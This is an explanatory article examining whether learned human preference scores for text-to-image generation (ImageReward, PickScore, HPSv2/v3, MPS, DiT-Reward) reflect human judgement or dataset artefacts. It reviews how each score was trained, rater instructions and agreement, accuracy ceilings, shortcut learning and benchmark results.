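# Whether learned human preference scores for images track human judgement or dataset artefacts

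## What a human preference score is and what it would mean to track human judgement

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written prompt. A human preference score is a number that estimates how well people would like that image as an answer to the prompt. A second model, called the preference model, computes the score from the prompt and the image. To build a preference model, researchers show people two images generated from the same prompt, record which one each person picks, and train a network to score the picked image higher. Three of the best-known preference models, ImageReward, PickScore and version 2 of the Human Preference Score (HPSv2), date from 2023 and are still in use. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) includes all three among its evaluation metrics.

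Researchers turned to learned preference scores because asking people is slow and expensive, and the older automatic measures were poor substitutes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real photographs and ignores the prompts. CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into one space, scores how similar an image and a text are, but it was not trained on human preferences. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ranked six generators by human votes and found that the FID ranking had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human one, where 1 would mean the same order.

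A preference score can also fail as a stand-in for human judgement, in a way that is harder to notice. People may pick an image because it shows what the prompt asks for (its faithfulness) or because it is pleasing to look at (its aesthetic quality). A network can match many of their choices by responding to colour, polish or pretty faces, if the images people pick usually have those features.

### From choices to a score

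The standard recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning paired comparisons into a scale. Each image has a score, and the probability that people prefer image A to image B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid converts the gap between two images' scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If image A scores 1.2 and image B scores 0.8, the gap is 0.4 and the probability is about 0.60, a prediction that six people in ten would choose A. A gap of 2 gives 0.88.

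Training starts from the recorded choices and works backwards to the scores. For each choice the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log sigmoid(score of chosen image − score of rejected image)

averaged over the dataset. In the example the loss is 0.51 if the person chose A and 0.91 if the person chose B. Each training step changes the network's weights a little to bring the loss down, which widens the gap after a choice of A and narrows it after a choice of B. The push is larger the less probable the choice was under the current scores: 0.40 for a choice of A, 0.60 for a choice of B. If 60 people out of 100 choose A, the pushes balance at a gap of about 0.4, so the gap comes to encode how divided people are.

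Only the differences between images' scores for the same prompt affect the predicted preference probabilities, so adding 10 to every score for that prompt changes none of them. Scores from different models also have no common unit. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion v2.0 averages about 27 on HPSv2's benchmark and −0.24 on that of its successor, HPSv3. The loss doesn't include people's reasons for choosing an image. The recorded choice is the same whether someone picks an image for the sunset or because it has the right number of boats.

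Developers have trained these scores in different ways. Xu and colleagues had people rank four to nine images per prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, up to 36 from a ranking of nine. PickScore, from *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), was trained with a loss that also accepts ties, counting a tie as half a vote for each image, which pulls the two scores together. Its training also gave less weight to examples whose prompts recur often, so that a few popular prompts would not dominate. To limit the damage from inconsistent labels, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced each image's single score during training with a mean and a spread, and averaged the Bradley–Terry probability over both images' spreads.

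### The main models

Preference models differ in their underlying network and in the comparisons they learned from. PickScore and HPSv2 (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023, *Human Preference Score v2*) are retrained versions of CLIP. One half of the network turns the prompt into a list of numbers and the other half does the same for the image. The score is the dot product of the two lists, so the prompt and image are combined only at the last step. ImageReward uses BLIP, another image-and-text network, and mixes the features of the prompt and image before it computes a score. The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), introduced in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also starts from CLIP. It takes a third input that specifies the kind of judgement wanted, so it can return separate scores for aesthetics and for the match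 with the prompt.

Newer models, such as HPSv3, start from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the largest model in the table below on votes from Arena, a public site where users compare the output of competing models.

| Model | Source | Base network | Dataset | Comparisons |
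|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Xu and colleagues, 2023 | BLIP | ImageRewardDB | 136,892 |
| PickScore | Kirstain and colleagues, 2023 | CLIP-H | Pick-a-Pic | 583,747 |
| HPSv2 | Wu and colleagues, 2023 | CLIP-H | HPDv2 | 798,090 |
| MPS | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | CLIP-H | MHP | 918,315 |
| HPSv3 | Ma and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2-VL-7B | HPDv3 | 1.17 million |
| Arena reward model | Ban and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | Arena votes | about 5 million |

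The counts for ImageReward, HPSv2 and MPS include pairs held back for testing. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues also mention 1.5 million training pairs without explaining why the two figures differ. They give HPSv3's base as Qwen2-VL, which is also the default in the released *HPSv3* software, but some later papers, including *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), give it as the newer Qwen2.5-VL. The discrepancy matters for any study that compares HPSv3 with its base network.

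A developer can also skip the preference data and ask a general VLM to judge images. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, asked a VLM whether an image was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. Ban and colleagues used a language model to break 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes, relations and style. A VLM then answered the questions for each image, and the share of "yes" answers served as a faithfulness score. Such a judge cannot have learned the quirks of a preference dataset it was not trained on, but it keeps any biases from its general training and has not been fitted to people's taste in pictures.

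### What people use the scores for

To rank generators, an evaluator runs each one on the same prompts and compares their average scores. Wu and colleagues compiled 3,200 prompts in four styles for this purpose. Ma and colleagues used 12,000 prompts and 11 generators, for a total of 132,000 images.

A user can also select images by score, generating many for one prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one, as Xu and colleagues did with batches of 64. Selecting by score can also produce training data without human raters. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, scored candidates made from different random seeds. For each prompt, it used the highest-scoring candidate as the "preferred" example and the lowest-scoring one as the "rejected" example for further training.

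The most demanding use of a preference score is as a training reward, where the generator is trained to produce images that score higher. Xu and colleagues trained a diffusion generator directly on the score's gradient. This kind of generator starts from noise and cleans it up in steps, 40 in their case, and they passed the gradient back into the generator at a randomly chosen step among the last ten or so. Other developers use reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator.

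Different errors matter in each of these uses. Ranking generators by their average score over thousands of images cancels random errors, but a consistent bias towards saturated colour remains and raises the score of every generator with saturated output. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 images favours images that the preference model overrates. Training makes this worse, because the generator changes in whatever way raises the score and may soon produce images unlike any that people compared. When the score rises because of the preference model's errors and the images get no better, the result is called reward hacking.

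### Three things "tracks human judgement" can mean

The usual evidence for a preference model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of image pairs in which it gives the higher score to the image people chose. Random guessing gives 50%. Papers that allow ties count differently. Kirstain and colleagues gave a full point when the prediction and label agreed and half a point when exactly one of them was a tie, and random guessing scored 56.8% on their test set under that rule. Accuracy depends on the pairs as much as on the model. Choosing between two good images from the same generator is harder, for models and people, than choosing between a sharp image and a smeared one.

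In its weakest sense, "tracks human judgement" means that the score predicts people's choices on data similar to its training data. The developer tests this by training on some of the dataset's pairs and measuring accuracy on the rest. The test pairs have images from the same generators and prompts from the same source as the training pairs, and the same kind of people chose between the images under the same instructions.

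A stronger claim is that the score also predicts choices when the generators are newer, the prompts are of other kinds, or the raters are different from those in its training data. Such a difference between the training data and the data being scored is called distribution shift. Anyone who ranks a 2026 generator with a 2023 score relies on this claim, whether or not it has been tested for that generator. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) provides one test, with 1,000 expert-labelled text-to-image pairs from recent systems.

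The third claim concerns what the score measures. A developer who uses a score to make images follow prompts more closely needs it to measure faithfulness to the prompt, and defects such as distorted hands, separately from general attractiveness. A single overall choice between two images doesn't separate these qualities. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked raters to score each image on aesthetics, quality of detail, match with the prompt, and overall preference. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for two boats on a river. The left image is more attractive, but the right one matches the prompt more closely. A score can predict overall choices well, on both old and new data, and still be no use for identifying which image better matches the prompt.

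Su and colleagues put this point into a formula. Take the average score an image would receive over many different prompts and treat it as the image-only part. Whatever the score for the actual prompt adds or subtracts is the prompt-dependent part:

score(image, prompt) = image-only part + prompt-dependent part

If each image's score is the sum of an image-only part, which is the same under any prompt, and a part that measures fit to the prompt, A's 1.2 could be 1.0 + 0.2 and B's 0.8 could be 0.1 + 0.7. B fits the prompt better, but A wins because of its image-only part. Training on ordinary pairs does not rule this out, because both parts contribute to the gap between the scores and the loss falls whichever part widens it. If the image stays the same and the prompt changes, the image-only part cancels and the gap depends only on the response to the prompt.

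A preference score can reasonably depend heavily on the image alone, because people care how pictures look and a mangled hand is a defect whatever the prompt. But the score is misleading if someone reads it as a measure of how faithfully the image follows the prompt.

### Rater bias, sampling artefacts and shortcuts

Critics often describe preference scores as measures of surface appeal. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, groups HPS with a plain aesthetic predictor as scores that emphasise colour and visual appeal. Even where this is true, the cause may be the preferences of the people who chose between the images, the make-up of the dataset, or the trained network.

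Rater bias is a leaning in the people who made the choices, and a preference model can reproduce it accurately. For example, the instructions for HPSv2's dataset included two sample images for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". One had elf ears instead of horns, and the other was blurry, with repeated and badly structured parts. Wu and colleagues told their raters to put the elf-eared cat first, under a general rule that an image with better looks and fidelity ranks above one that matches the prompt better. A model that scores the elf-eared cat higher is therefore predicting its raters' preference correctly.

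A sampling artefact comes from the choice of generators, prompts and image pairs in the dataset. Wu and colleagues found the word "artstation", the name of a site for digital art, in 28.5% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a collection of user prompts that both ImageReward and HPSv2 drew on. They used ChatGPT to remove such style words from the prompts for HPSv2. Given a prompt for a portrait of a knight that ends in "artstation", one generator might produce a glossy digital painting, while another, not trained on the word, produces a plain picture. If the first generator also draws better hands, raters who look only at hands will keep choosing its images, and the data will show a preference for gloss even though no rater was judging it.

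A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on because it predicted people's choices in training, even though people were not judging that feature. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons were in the other two. The network learned to classify by position, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but could only guess once the positions changed. A preference model that learned from the knights to reward gloss would fail in the same way if, for a request for four stop signs, it scored a glossy image with three signs above a plain one with four that people chose.

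Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a network actually learns. A sampling artefact creates such an opportunity, but a given network may not learn to use it. Testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset cannot show whether it did, because those pairs contain the same artefact and a network that relies on it can still be highly accurate.

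Finding out why a score favours a particular feature takes a more specific test. Suppose a score rises with colour saturation. The tester shows people from the original pool, under the original instructions, two copies of an image that differ only in saturation. If they pick the more saturated copy about as often as the score gap predicts, the model has reproduced rater bias. If they have no preference and the score still rises, saturation is a shortcut. The tester can then look for the source of the shortcut in the dataset. If saturated images won more often in pairs that mix two generators but not in pairs from a single generator, the choice of generators created the pattern. About 20% of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues collected come from a single generator, so their data would allow this comparison.

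Instead of running such a test, Ban and colleagues randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation during training so that their model would depend less on them. This makes the model less likely to use these properties as a shortcut, but it would also make it less likely to learn a real preference for rich colour, if the voters had one.

Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favoured more attractive images than plain CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt. Their users may have wanted the more attractive images. Alternatively, the better generators in Pick-a-Pic may have made more attractive images, and the network may have learned to score attractiveness. These explanations are hard to tell apart without a controlled comparison.

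## What the human comparisons record

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 were all trained on human choices, but the people who made them had different tasks. The table shows how Xu and colleagues (ImageRewardDB), Kirstain and colleagues (Pick-a-Pic), Wu and colleagues (HPDv2) and Ma and colleagues (HPDv3) collected their data.

| Dataset | Who chose | People per comparison | Prompts | Images |
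|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | Trained annotators from a labelling company | One, plus a quality check | Users' prompts from DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB |
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a public web app | One | The same users' own | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, variants of Stable Diffusion XL |
| HPDv2 | 57 contractors | One for training, ten for testing | DiffusionDB prompts rewritten by ChatGPT; photo captions | Four generators and real photographs for training, five more generators for testing |
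| HPDv3 | Crowd workers who passed a test; users of the generator Midjourney | 9 to 19; one for Midjourney | HPDv2, captions of photographs, Midjourney users' prompts | 16 generators and real photographs |

Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted, including anything the prompt left out. Most of the other raters judged images for a stranger's prompt. The annotators for ImageRewardDB and HPDv2 also worked with machine translations of the prompts. Xu and colleagues told the ImageRewardDB annotators to look up unfamiliar artists and styles, but let them judge the image as a whole if a word they didn't understand made no difference to the rating. Faithfulness to a named style may therefore have had little effect on their choices.

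When ChatGPT rewrote prompts for HPDv2, it removed much of the stylistic detail. One user had asked for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting in the manner of two named artists, and ChatGPT reduced this to a regal depiction of the goddess. If one generator produces a painting and another produces something like a photograph, both images match the new prompt, so the rater's choice between them reflects taste.

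### What the raters were told

HPDv2's instructions put image quality ahead of faithfulness to the prompt. Wu and colleagues asked raters to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and to use the prompt only to choose between images that were about equally attractive. In their example of such a tie, the prompt describes a ginger mouse who is a mechanic, and the image that shows a mechanic wins. The preference for attractive images therefore comes from the developers' instructions as much as from the raters' own taste.

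ImageRewardDB has a similar rule, but it gives less weight to polish than HPDv2's does. Xu and colleagues told annotators that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than matching the prompt. By fidelity they mainly meant freedom from mistakes. For example, Spider-Man should have two legs and a unicorn should have one horn. They made an exception for an image that clearly matches the prompt better and is only slightly worse in other respects.

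For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues asked raters to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, without ranking these by priority, and pick the image they preferred. The instructions reminded raters not to consider only how well the image fits the text. In two sample records, the average time per comparison was 9.6 and 5.7 seconds, and the fastest answers took about one second. That is enough time to see which image is more attractive, but not to check an image against the counts and positions in a long prompt. Pick-a-Pic's users, who received no such guidance, clicked on the image they preferred or declared a tie. Kirstain and colleagues banned people who judged unreasonably fast.

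People can disregard how good an image looks when asked to. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), raters checked objects, counts, colours and positions against the prompt, and were told not to favour an image for being more pleasing or realistic unless the prompt required it. Their average agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had built each pair of images so that one was correct, which makes agreement easier.

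### What people weigh in an overall judgement

Instructions only partly explain why looks count for so much. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images from open generators. Each rater gave an overall verdict and separate verdicts on aesthetics, style, anatomy, visual glitches, composition (the position and number of things), and whether the requested objects were there. The written definitions did not specify which of these should matter most.

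The overall verdict correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that this attribute may be relatively unimportant to people. But the correlation would also be low if both images in most pairs contained the requested objects, because raters would then have few differences to report, however much they cared. Composition, which is also part of faithfulness, did correlate strongly with the overall verdict. So although the study is good evidence that people care a lot about how an image looks, it only weakly supports the claim that they ignore the prompt.

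The correlations may also be inflated because one person filled in all seven scales for a pair, and someone who liked an image in general may have marked it up on everything. Using AI researchers as raters seems to matter less. When Parthasarathy and colleagues compared part of the data with ratings by college students, the two sets of ratings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.88.

### How often people agree

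Xu and colleagues measured agreement for ImageRewardDB on 40 prompts (778 pairs) outside the test set. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers did so 71.2% of the time. The test set came from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than other annotators did, so its labels may be somewhat more consistent than those for the 40 prompts.

HPDv2 has two conflicting agreement figures. Wu and colleagues report that two raters agreed on 78.1% of comparisons in the test set. Ma and colleagues give HPDv2 an average "convergence" of 59.9%, against 76.5% for HPDv3. They describe convergence as agreement among annotators but give no formula, and the 59.9% and 78.1% cannot be the same measure applied to the same pairs. Their comparison suggests that HPDv3's raters agreed more than HPDv2's, but neither figure is comparable with ImageRewardDB's 65.3%.

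Pick-a-Pic's users each judged their own images, so Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices. These outsiders scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for guessing, under a rule that gives half points for ties. The researchers attribute the modest result to the outsiders not knowing what the users had in mind.

Agreement depends heavily on which images people compare. In HPDv2's test set, it ranges from 61.6% for FuseDream against VQGAN+CLIP, two early generators of similar quality, to 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against the much weaker GLIDE. It is 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0, almost the same as in ImageRewardDB, whose images all come from Stable Diffusion. The higher overall agreement in HPDv2 may therefore reflect easier pairs more than better raters.

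### The ceiling on accuracy

When people disagree, no model can match all their choices. Suppose that for every pair the same share of people, q, prefers the more popular image. Two people agree if both choose it or both choose the other one:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two people choose the same image 60% of the time, a perfect predictor, one that always names the more popular image, would match a single person's choice only about 72% of the time.

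In practice some pairs are easy and others are close, which lowers the ceiling on accuracy. If people are unanimous on 20% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 80%, two people still agree 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), but the best possible accuracy is now also 60%. For any agreement rate, the ceiling lies somewhere between that rate and q.

| Comparisons | Agreement between two people | Highest possible accuracy on single choices |
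|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB, 40 prompts | 65.3% | 65–78% |
| HPDv2, whole test set | 78.1% | 78–87% |
| HPDv2, only sources that also appear in training | about 66% | 66–79% |

If the 59.9% and 76.5% reported by Ma and colleagues were plain agreement rates, the upper limits would be 72% and 86%.

HPDv2's training images come from four generators and a set of photographs. In the test set, agreement between raters on pairs from these five sources ranges from 62% to 71% (last row of the table). Each group of training images was ranked by only one person. If the training pairs are about as hard as the test pairs from the same sources, between a fifth and a third of the training labels go against the majority's preference.

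Accuracy can be much higher when each test label combines several people's votes, because individual departures from the majority tend to cancel out. With q at 0.72, the majority in a group of three people choose the more popular image 81% of the time, rising to 92% for nine people and 98% for nineteen. A perfect predictor's accuracy rises by the same amounts, even though people disagree as much as before. In HPDv2, a single rater agreed with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time and with another single rater 78.1% of the time.

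In ImageRewardDB, the pattern is reversed: an annotator matched the majority only 53.9% of the time, less often than they matched another individual annotator. The arithmetic above cannot produce this result. The agreement figures for this dataset come from just 40 prompts, so they are best treated as rough.

A model can also agree with the majority more often than most single raters do without being a better judge, because training averages over many raters' choices. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a test of how generators handle negation, scored each person against the majority of two others but scored automatic judges against the majority of all three, which is a less noisy target. Its researchers point out that an automatic judge with a higher score is therefore not necessarily more reliable than a human.

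### Error or taste

Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, and some from real differences in taste. A developer who treats it all as error will train a model on an average taste that few people hold. Wu and colleagues say that carelessness and differences in taste are usually hard to tell apart in HPDv2. They also did not record which annotator made which choice, so nobody can check whether a dissenting rater was consistent.

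Pick-a-Pic uses anonymous identifiers to record which user made each comparison. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used them to fit separate preferences for the 631 users with the most comparisons, holding back 50 pairs from each to test the predictions. If a model fitted to one person predicts that person's new choices better than a general model does, the difference reflects that person's taste.

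In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated a set of images again after six months. The two rounds agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.54), though most changes were between neighbouring scores. The researchers examined the changed ratings and concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people's communities. This is one person on a specialised task, but it shows that ratings can change for reasons other than carelessness.

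### How the choice of pairs can mislead a model

Every pair in HPDv2 compares images from two different generators, or a generated image with a photograph. If one generator usually wins, a network can predict many of the choices by recognising that generator's look. The same is possible with Pick-a-Pic, whose users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to Stable Diffusion 2.1. They also tended to prefer Stable Diffusion XL images made at a guidance scale of 9 to those made at 3 (the guidance scale sets how strongly the prompt steers the generator). Public arena votes, such as the 5 million on over 100 generators that Ban and colleagues used after removing careless voters, carry the same risk.

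The risk varies between datasets. Wu and colleagues tested an aesthetic predictor that is not given the prompt. It chose the same image as people in 76.8% of HPDv2's test comparisons but only 57.4% of ImageRewardDB's, where every image comes from Stable Diffusion. A model can therefore do well on HPDv2 without making much use of the prompt. The result does not prove generator recognition, because real differences in quality and the instruction to put looks first would both produce it too.

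In the Pick-a-Pic app, the preferred image stays on the screen after each choice and a new one replaces the other, so a well-liked image can win several comparisons in a row. Prompts also recur. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples use the 4.7% of distinct prompts that appear more than 50 times. The later release has 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026), but only 58,960 prompts. The subjects chosen by a few users can therefore strongly influence a model unless its training corrects for the repetition, as PickScore's did.

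Ma and colleagues used an automatic aesthetic predictor to select the photographs in HPDv3. They gathered about 5 million images from the internet and kept 57,759, taking the top 10% in each category by predicted score. They had noticed that the standard open predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, so they first retrained it on 20,000 annotated images. A vision-language model then described each photograph, and image generators produced competing images from the description.

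In these pairs the photograph has an advantage both because it has the look that the aesthetic predictor scores highly and because the prompt was written to fit it. If raters usually choose the photograph, the data cannot show whether they chose it for its faithfulness to the prompt, its realism or its polish. A network may learn to reward whichever of these is easiest to detect. That would be a sampling artefact even if every rater judged carefully, whereas a preference among raters for attractive faces would be rater bias.

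Ma and colleagues then dropped the pairs on which people were divided, training only on comparisons with a confidence above 0.95. In one of their examples, eight of nine raters agreed and the confidence was 0.98. If the cutoff amounts to requiring that at least eight of nine raters agree, it would keep about 93% of the pairs on which 95% of people prefer the same image, 23% of those with a 72% majority, and 4% of those with an even split.

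This filter removes errors very well. When 72% of people prefer one image, the chance that eight of nine raters choose the other is under one in a thousand. But the filter also removes most of the close comparisons, including those where people disagree because their tastes differ. Most of the remaining pairs have an obvious winner. They give a model little evidence of how divided people are, so a wide gap between two scores may overstate how many people would prefer the higher-scoring image. They also include fewer examples of the fine distinctions that matter when someone compares two good generators.

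Ma and colleagues took 150,000 training pairs from cases in which a Midjourney user had received four images for a prompt and picked one. These choices did not go through this vote or any other check by a second person, but the user knew what the prompt was meant to produce. All four images also came from the same generator, so the model cannot predict the choice by recognising which generator is better.

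Nearly half of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs come from older datasets: 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPDv2 and 120,000 from ImageRewardDB. To filter the HPDv2 pairs, Ma and colleagues trained a model on hand-picked good examples and used it to select which pairs to keep. If it kept the pairs whose labels matched its predictions, it removed mistakes along with any human choices it had not learned to predict. The remaining pairs still carry labels from raters who were instructed to put an image's appearance ahead of its match to the prompt.

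## Agreement with people on the original test sets

Preference models predict human choices held out from training better than chance, and better than the measures they replaced. Xu and colleagues set aside 466 prompts with 6,399 comparisons to test ImageReward, and trained it on the other 8,000 or so prompts. ImageReward gave the higher score to the chosen image in 65.1% of the test comparisons. The figure was 54.8% for CLIP similarity and 57.4% for an aesthetic predictor whose only input is the image. BLIP, the network ImageReward is built on, scored 57.8% before any training on preferences. *DPOK* (2023), a paper on training image generators by reinforcement learning, reports almost exactly the same accuracy for ImageReward on these comparisons.

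Raters disagree so often about these images that even a perfect predictor might not do much better than 65%. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised ImageReward's accuracy by only two points, and much larger models have since added about two more. Accuracy is higher when the question is simpler. *DPOK* also collected yes-or-no judgements of images made from short prompts about colours, counts, locations and combinations of these, and built pairs from the answers. ImageReward agreed with people on 86% of the colour pairs, 80% of the location pairs and 74% of the counting pairs.

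The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent on four test sets. Random guessing scores 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic, because of how that test set counts ties, and 50% on the others. Ma and colleagues compiled most of the figures, and the last row comes from *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

| Scorer | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H similarity | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
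| Aesthetic predictor (image only) | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward (2023) | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore (2023) | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| MPS (2024) | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 66.8 | 72.8 (65.1 when re-measured) | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DiT-Reward (2026) | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |

Of the four test sets, HPDv3 has the most recent generators, and no model from 2023 or 2024 gets above 66% on it. Those models' results on the older sets are now mostly of historical interest. HPSv3 gets 76.9%, which seems to have required both a larger network and newer data. Ma and colleagues found that CLIP reached only 63.5% on HPDv3 when trained on the same data as HPSv3, and that HPSv3's network reached 66.6% when trained on HPDv2 alone.

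HPSv3 gets almost a quarter of the HPDv3 test pairs wrong. Ma and colleagues describe a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset's labels. If the test pairs met it, nearly all of them have a clear winner, so HPSv3 could still improve.

### DiT-Reward

Yang and colleagues trained their preference model on the same mixture of data as HPSv3 but built it from a very different network, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The generator normally removes noise from a compressed version of an image, guided by the prompt. They gave it a finished image with a trace of noise added and read out the signals from four of its 38 layers. They averaged the signals over the image and trained a small network to convert them into a score, while also adjusting the generator's weights.

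DiT-Reward beats HPSv3 by less than one point on ImageRewardDB, HPDv2 and HPDv3. The two networks are very different, so their close scores suggest that training choices now limit accuracy more than network type does. Size still matters, since a version of DiT-Reward built on a smaller generator reached only 71.5% on HPDv3.

The results for HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic conflict. Ma and colleagues report 72.8%, but Yang and colleagues measured 65.1% when they ran the released model under PickScore's official test procedure, and they do not explain the gap of nearly eight points. Different treatment of ties may account for some of it. If the lower figure is right, the 2023 model PickScore is still the most accurate in the table on its own test set.

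### PickScore against human experts

Kirstain and colleagues called PickScore's performance superhuman because it scored 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic's test set, against 68.0% for the friends and colleagues they called human experts. So PickScore predicted users' choices about as well as other people did. It cannot have judged the images better than the users themselves, because the test counted the users' choices as the correct answers.

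The result is weak even as a comparison with outsiders. The test set has 500 examples, so each percentage has a standard error of about two points, and the 2.5-point lead could easily be chance. Ties may also have favoured the model, because Kirstain and colleagues tuned each model's threshold for declaring a tie on separate examples, while the experts had to work out for themselves when a user would have called one. At least 13.6% of the examples must have been ties for guessing to score 56.8%, since under the scoring rule a guesser averages 50% by never declaring a tie and 50% plus half the share of real ties by always declaring one.

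Even people who know something of these users' taste find their preferences hard to predict. *PrefGen* (2025), a paper on personalised image generation, reports that people were 57.6% accurate on Pick-a-Pic when they looked at images a user had liked and disliked, then guessed which of two others the user preferred. Random guessing would be 50% accurate, so a model could outperform people at this task and still predict poorly.

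People's ratings of the images PickScore selects are better evidence that it is useful. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 test prompts and kept the one with the highest score. Raters preferred PickScore's selection to CLIP's 71.3% of the time, to the aesthetic predictor's 85.1% of the time, and to a single ordinary image from the same generator 71.4% of the time. PickScore's selections seem to combine visual appeal with a close match to the prompt. They had a higher aesthetic score than CLIP's selections for 68.5% of prompts, and a higher CLIP similarity than the aesthetic predictor's for 90.5%.

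Xu and colleagues ran a similar trial, taking the top three images from batches of 9, 25 and 64. ImageReward's selections won 77.1% of comparisons with random selections and 69.3% of those with CLIP's.

### How far a scorer gets without the prompt

Some of this agreement does not require the prompt. On HPDv2 and HPDv3, the aesthetic predictor is more accurate than ImageReward, even though only ImageReward takes the prompt as input. CLIP similarity, which measures only how well image and prompt match, is no better than chance on HPDv3. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*. They argue that CLIP's score falls when an image contains a lot of detail that the prompt doesn't mention, as images people like often do.

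On Pick-a-Pic the aesthetic predictor does no better than guessing, which might suggest that the image alone gives little away there. But this predictor was not trained on Pick-a-Pic users' choices. Ba and colleagues trained a version of CLIP on such choices using only the images, and tested it on pairs from the later release of Pick-a-Pic:

| Scorer | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor (image only) | 50.9% |
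| CLIP similarity | 64.3% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% |
| Ba and colleagues' image-only scorer | 65.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% |
| PickScore | 74.8% |

A scorer with no access to the prompt therefore matches ImageReward on these pairs and comes within two points of HPSv2. PickScore's lead of almost ten points over this scorer is some evidence that it uses the prompt. The comparison is imperfect because Ba and colleagues also trained their scorer for a second task, and an image-only model trained only on users' choices might do better than 65%. Retraining PickScore on the same choices with the prompts removed would be a fairer test.

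The second task shows that a high accuracy figure can be misleading. For each Pick-a-Pic pair, Ba and colleagues had a language model write a more detailed prompt and a newer generator produce a third image from it. They designed the task so that this image counted as the best of the three. Their image-only scorer ranked it above the other two in 100% of test cases. Averaged over all the comparisons, the image-only scorer reaches 88.5% accuracy and PickScore 79.0%, even though PickScore is much better at predicting what users chose. The perfect result is probably because a network can easily tell the newer generator's images from the older ones.

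### Ranking whole generators

Preference scores are much better at ranking generators than at judging single pairs. Ma and colleagues compared several scores with a human ranking of generators on their benchmark:

| Scorer | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 0.94 |
| HPSv2 | 0.87 |
| PickScore | 0.81 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 |
| Aesthetic predictor (image only) | 0.76 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.30 |

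HPSv3 scores 0.82 on another measure, Kendall's tau, which means it orders about 91% of the pairs of generators as people do.

Earlier studies also found good agreement. ImageReward put six generators in the same order as Xu and colleagues did when they ranked the images themselves. Kirstain and colleagues ran a harder test on 45 variants of four generators, many of which differed only in guidance scale. They gave each variant an Elo rating based on 14,000 choices by real users, then recalculated the ratings from each scoring model's predictions. PickScore's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP.

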